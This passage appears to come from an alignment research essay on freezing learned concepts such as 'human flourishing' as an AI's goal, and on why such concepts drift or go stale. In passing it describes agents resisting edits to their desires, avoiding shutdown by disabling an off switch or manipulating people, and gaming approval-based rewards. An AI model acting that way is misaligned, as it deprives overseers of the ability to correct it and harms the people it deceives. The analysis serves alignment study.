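where $c_i$ is how strongly the agent associates the plan with concept $i$, and $v_i$ is how good the agent finds that concept. Belief learning changes the $c_i$ and desire learning changes the $v_i$. Byrnes's proposal raises the value of "human flourishing" far above the others. It then switches off desire learning, or limits it so that this value can't fade and no other can rival it.

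The values $v_i$ are a readout of the agent's concepts. Fixing these values is like freezing a probe, because the weights that compute the concepts can still change.

Imperfect rewards are the reason to stop desire learning. The longer it runs, the more closely the agent's desires match the reward, including the reward's mistakes. Byrnes notes that if the reward depends on human approval, an agent could learn to get approval by kidnapping people's families.

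One could find the concept by recording which of the agent's units become active when someone in a video says "human flourishing". Byrnes concedes that this might instead find the concept of a person saying those words, so the result would need further checks.

John Wentworth (2022) makes a similar proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumes that a trained AI contains a general search process that can pursue any goal it receives, and that the AI's concepts roughly match human ones. Researchers would find the concept they want and make it the goal of the search. Byrnes expects programmers to build beliefs and desires as separate parts, whereas Wentworth expects training to produce one structure that contains both. One commenter objected that capable systems rely on shortcuts that suit only one goal. For example, a chess program's knowledge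 of which positions win is little help in keeping as many pawns as possible.

Wentworth would not want to try his idea on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. Byrnes called his version a plan for "mediocre alignment" and has since become more pessimistic about it.

### Why belief learning has to continue

Byrnes argues that developers could limit desire learning but not belief learning, because an agent has to keep learning how the world works to get anything important done. In another essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he gives the example of an AI that spends six months working out a strategy for a new company and bases all its later decisions on what it has learned. He expects such an agent's weights to keep changing as it works, and the changes to accumulate until it is effectively a different AI.

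A concept like human flourishing is a loose bundle of associations, and learning changes them. A fixed value attached to the concept therefore rests on what Byrnes calls "a foundation of shifting sand".

An agent can learn without changing its weights, as when a language model keeps notes and rereads them. But rereading the notes would change its activations, which can be enough to break a readout. In the Gemma 3 experiment described at the start, a conversation reversed a factuality readout on some questions although the weights stayed the same.

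### A concept that drifts or falls behind

If the upstream weights can change, the concept's meaning may change too. Freezing them leaves the concept only as precise as it was at that point, and it can't be updated with what the rest of the agent learns afterward.

*The Pointer Resolution Problem* illustrates the second case with an 18th-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. A helpful listener could explain that souls aren't really what the altruist cares about, and discuss which beings matter morally and why. Or the listener could guess what the altruist wanted to find out and answer "yes" or "no" accordingly. A strictly frozen concept allows neither response, because it can only be used to test whether animals match an 18th-century idea of a soul.

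According to the essay, training makes a concept only as precise as the training task requires. An agent directed at such a concept would probably behave well for a while. As it learned more, it would find several ways to extend the concept and no basis in the original for choosing among them. One reader replied that moral status is about as confused an idea as the soul. If so, people today could be in the altruist's position, and fixing their best current concept would repeat the mistake.

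Byrnes considers what an agent might do when a plan fits some of a concept's associations well and others badly. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with better ones that start with no value, and so become indifferent to what its makers cared about. This last outcome could happen even if the old concept and its value stayed the same.

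### Fixed activations and fixed meaning

A concept has fixed activations if the same inputs always produce the same reading. It has a fixed meaning if it continues to refer to what its makers cared about, including in situations they never considered.

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI safety researcher gives the example of an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people captioned "happy" and unsmiling people captioned "sad". At first the AI doesn't need to distinguish the expression from the caption, because they always agree. Later it becomes able to change the captions, and they no longer always match the expressions.

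In the two-weight unit, let the first input be the size of the smile and the second the size of the word "happy", so the training pictures are (1,1) and (0,0). With weights (1,1), the unit gives 2 and 0. It gives the same readings with weights (2,0), which respond only to the smile, and with weights (0,2), which respond only to the caption. Training could therefore turn a smile detector into a caption detector without changing the reading on any of these pictures.

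| Picture | Weights (1,1) | Weights (2,0) | Weights (0,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, captioned "happy" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsmiling, captioned "sad" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsmiling, captioned "happy" | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Unsmiling, "happy" in letters ten times as large | 10 | 0 | 20 |

This is the familiar limit of probe inputs, but freezing the weights doesn't solve the problem either. With the weights frozen at (1,1), each possible picture always produces the same activations. The unsmiling person under a huge caption still scores 10, five times as high as someone who is smiling, so an agent looking for the highest reading would print bigger captions.

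The makers presumably cared about whether people were happy, not about smiles or captions. The agent may learn a great deal about happiness later, but a frozen unit that receives only the smile and the caption can't use that knowledge. A frozen parallel copy of the network would have the same limitation.

Armstrong calls carrying a concept across such a break concept extrapolation. His group has built a test in which an AI has to notice that two features no longer occur together and propose several ways to extend its goal. One of his examples shows why people can't do all of this in advance. Suppose an AI learns to tell pictures of two zeros, one above the other, from pictures of two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the AI could use almost any piece of either digit to tell the pictures apart. Only later pictures reveal which features can vary separately,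 so people can't know which ambiguities will matter when they freeze the concept.

### Waiting until the concept is well learned

The simplest reply is to freeze the concept later, when the agent understands it better. This should help, because a frozen concept can't improve. The experiment with potions and stones also showed that freezing a layer too early can block later abilities.

But waiting is risky because the agent needs a goal in the meantime, and that goal may be bad. Wentworth would therefore redirect the agent's search repeatedly during training, even when the search is only partly formed. Byrnes hopes for a period in which the agent already understands human flourishing but can't yet undermine its makers' plans.

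A capable agent might also resist a late edit. A man who has spent years on a nuclear disarmament project would refuse a drug that would make him content with the world as it is, since the project would then fail. Byrnes expects agents with long-term goals to protect their desires for the same reason. He considers this tendency very strong but not inevitable, since people often welcome changes in what they want.

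Freezing the concept later gives the agent a better version of it, but the agent keeps learning however late the freeze happens. If the agent eventually understands the world much better than its makers do, the frozen concept will still become outdated.

*The Pointer Resolution Problem* suggests directing the agent at the intended goal at every step of training, so that the concept becomes more precise as the agent becomes more capable. This keeps the concept from becoming outdated, but people must supply a good specification of the goal throughout, and the essay acknowledges that training on a vague or flawed one is risky. Continuous training also brings back the problem that led Byrnes to stop desire learning.

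### Choosing a more precise concept

Some concepts may be precise enough to survive anything the agent learns. Armstrong points out that relativity changed the concept of energy slightly, but the new concept clearly continues the old one. Temperature is a harder case because the old idea has two successors: the physical quantity, which physicists define using energy and entropy, and the feeling of hot or cold. An agent with a goal about "temperature" would have had to choose between them.

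Byrnes thinks this approach might work but knows of no suitable concept. Such a concept would have to be precise in every future the agent could bring about, safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting society from other, uncontrolled AIs.

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) tests several candidates. One is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. An AI could avoid a shutdown by disabling the off switch or by persuading people not to press it, so a definition of corrigibility has to rule out manipulation. That requires distinguishing manipulation from good advice.

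Byrnes argues that people draw this distinction using their sense of free will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and the person presses it, the act seems to come from Bob's will rather than the other person's. This treats a person's will as having no causes. An agent that understood people well would see that everything they want has causes, including the true things the agent tells them, and the distinction would disappear.

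Byrnes also finds problems with more formal definitions of manipulation. One compares what a person wants after dealing with the AI to what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. But accurate information can change what people want, so this definition could count honest advice as manipulation. Byrnes later added that he may have overstated this problem. Another definition requires the AI not to care what people end up wanting. But explaining a difficult idea well means trying to make the listener understand it, and what people understand affects what they want.

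A confused concept can still be useful to people. The moon seems to follow a person walking at night, yet that person could work at NASA and calculate the paths of spacecraft. Byrnes notes that this works because the calculation doesn't use the faulty impression. An agent could likewise keep its old concept of manipulation while planning with a better model of people. The fixed representation would no longer restrain the agent because the rest of the network would have stopped using it.

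A commenter on the 2026 essay offered the best argument that a precise concept exists. Any general intelligence has to break problems into smaller ones, and the whole system would fail if the process working on one small problem could take over the others. The commenter inferred that capable minds must contain some rule against this, and that the rule might be a natural definition of non-manipulation. Byrnes replied that a human mind has no such separate processes and simply keeps the larger goal in the background while it works on a part. The commenter admitted that the argument leaves the rule unspecified, so it doesn't yet provide a concept to install.

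### Refusing whatever is unfamiliar

A reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay suggested that the only general solution might be pure conservatism, which would freeze both an agent's values and the representations those values depend on. Such an agent would act only where its old concepts clearly apply.

It would need a reliable way to recognize unfamiliar situations, and the concept's own reading can't provide one. In the table's example, a caption in letters twice the normal size, with no smile, gives the frozen unit a reading of 2, the same as an ordinary happy person. The check has to cover the whole situation, preferably using the agent's latest knowledge, so it can't be frozen too.

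An agent that refuses too much is harmless in most settings but not useful. Byrnes expects developers to respond by making it less cautious until it gets work done, and the caution that remains may not be enough. He also thinks AGI will need to carry out unusual strategies of its own to compete with uncontrolled AIs. Someone who only wants an agent for familiar work has less reason to reject conservatism.

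Conservatism also preserves old mistakes. Armstrong thinks the American founders' claim that all men are created equal led fairly directly to votes for women, although the founders did not intend that. Freezing the concept of equality in 1776 would have kept its narrower meaning.

### Updating only on trusted evidence

A less drastic option is to update the concept only when good evidence is available. Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain does something like this to detect other people. In his account, people are born with crude detectors for faces, voices and human touch, and a second detector uses their signals to learn what people are like. The second detector updates only when the crude ones indicate that someone is present, but it keeps running at other times, so thinking about an absent friend can activate it.

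We can write the rule as

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,s(x)\,\nabla_w\,\tfrac12\big(c(x)-y(x)\big)^2,$$

where $c(x)$ is the learned detector's reading, $y(x)$ is the answer from trusted evidence, $w$ are the detector's weights and $\eta$ is the step size. The switch $s(x)$ is 1 when trusted evidence is present and 0 otherwise.

Byrnes uses this to explain why people don't gradually learn to ignore those they can't see. He imagines a supernatural being who offers to destroy a planet of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea. Nobody would ever find out, but most people would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. That reaction might fade if every unpunished harm to someone far away updated the detector. It stays because the switch is off in those cases.

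This concept can improve, unlike a frozen one, and it doesn't learn from cases where the feedback is misleading, as ordinary training would. For an artificial agent, however, the rule controls only the detector's own weights. Belief learning keeps changing the activations the detector receives, so its output can drift whenever the switch is off. Trusted evidence would later correct the drift for people who are present, but nothing would check the detector's response to absent people or to aliens.

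Turning off updates can also preserve errors. Byrnes cites Scott Alexander's idea of trapped priors. If the mere thought of a spider causes fear, even thousands of harmless encounters may not correct that fear.

Living near other people doesn't guarantee learning compassion for them either. One reader pointed out that people lived alongside slaves for most of history and felt little compassion for them. Byrnes accepts that indifference is common and says he uses human kindness only to show that a mechanism for producing it is possible.

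The hardest part would be finding trusted evidence of human flourishing. No signal shows that a person's life is going well as simply as a face or voice shows that a person is there. Human ratings are the obvious substitute, but an agent might learn to influence them.

### Do current models already extend concepts well?

Today's language models seem to handle unfamiliar moral questions well, which may be the best reason to doubt that the problem is so hard. The reader who suggested pure conservatism as a last resort also argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus already reasons in detail about fairly unusual situations. Its moral sense comes from human writing and later training on written principles. This reader would rather the world be ruled by a being with Claude's morality than by a randomly chosen person.

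A commenter on *The Pointer Resolution Problem* addressed the altruist's question by arguing that a language model learns to work out what people mean, so it can understand a question about souls even if the concept is mistaken, just as it understands talk of vampires. The commenter thought one could simply ask the model what people would collectively want. Their main worry was that the wrong text in a prompt can disrupt this process.

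Armstrong is cautiously optimistic for another reason. An AI trained on videos of happy people might conclude that its goal is to produce more such videos. But an AI that understands the world well could also explain the videos as showing real people with real feelings. That explanation fits the videos far better than anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter, so the intended meaning should be among the leading candidates. Armstrong says he strongly believes this but has not proved it.

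Byrnes answers that the unusual situations in these examples aren't new to the models. The internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so the models' training data already includes people's judgments of strange futures. A truly new situation would be more like the one an ancient Egyptian would face in today's world.

He also warns that people can easily overestimate how well the concept extends. "Human flourishing" is largely another way of saying "good", so people judge whether a strange future counts as flourishing by their own sense of right and wrong, and their answer always seems sensible. An agent that has learned only the associations would lack that guide. After readers commented, however, Byrnes wrote that he might have been thinking about this point the wrong way.

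His broader answer, in *Foom & Doom 2*, is that language models' good behavior comes from imitating human text, which gives them most of their abilities along with human desires and habits. He expects future AGI to get its desires and behavior from rewards instead, though it would still learn about the world by observing it. Even if language models remain the leading design, he expects reinforcement learning to play a growing part and human text to matter less. Someone who expects imitation to remain central has much less reason to share his pessimism.

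The optimists' evidence is also about what models say, whereas the proposal depends on a fixed readout of a model's internals. A model answering a new moral question can use everything it knows, including what it has learned since the readout was fitted. Its success therefore supports a different kind of goal, in which the agent works out what people mean each time. Such a goal wouldn't become outdated, but it would depend on the agent's changing beliefs, which a fixed concept was supposed to make safe.

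Researchers could test part of this disagreement by training a model only on text from before 1900, fitting a readout for a concept such as cruelty, and then continuing training on later text. They could protect the readout in one copy of the model but not in another, then compare each copy's readout with its written answers about practices that did not exist in 1900. The later world would be new to the model, which would meet Byrnes's objection about science fiction. The test would still be easier than one involving a real agent, because nothing in the experiment would be searching for situations that score highly for the wrong reasons.
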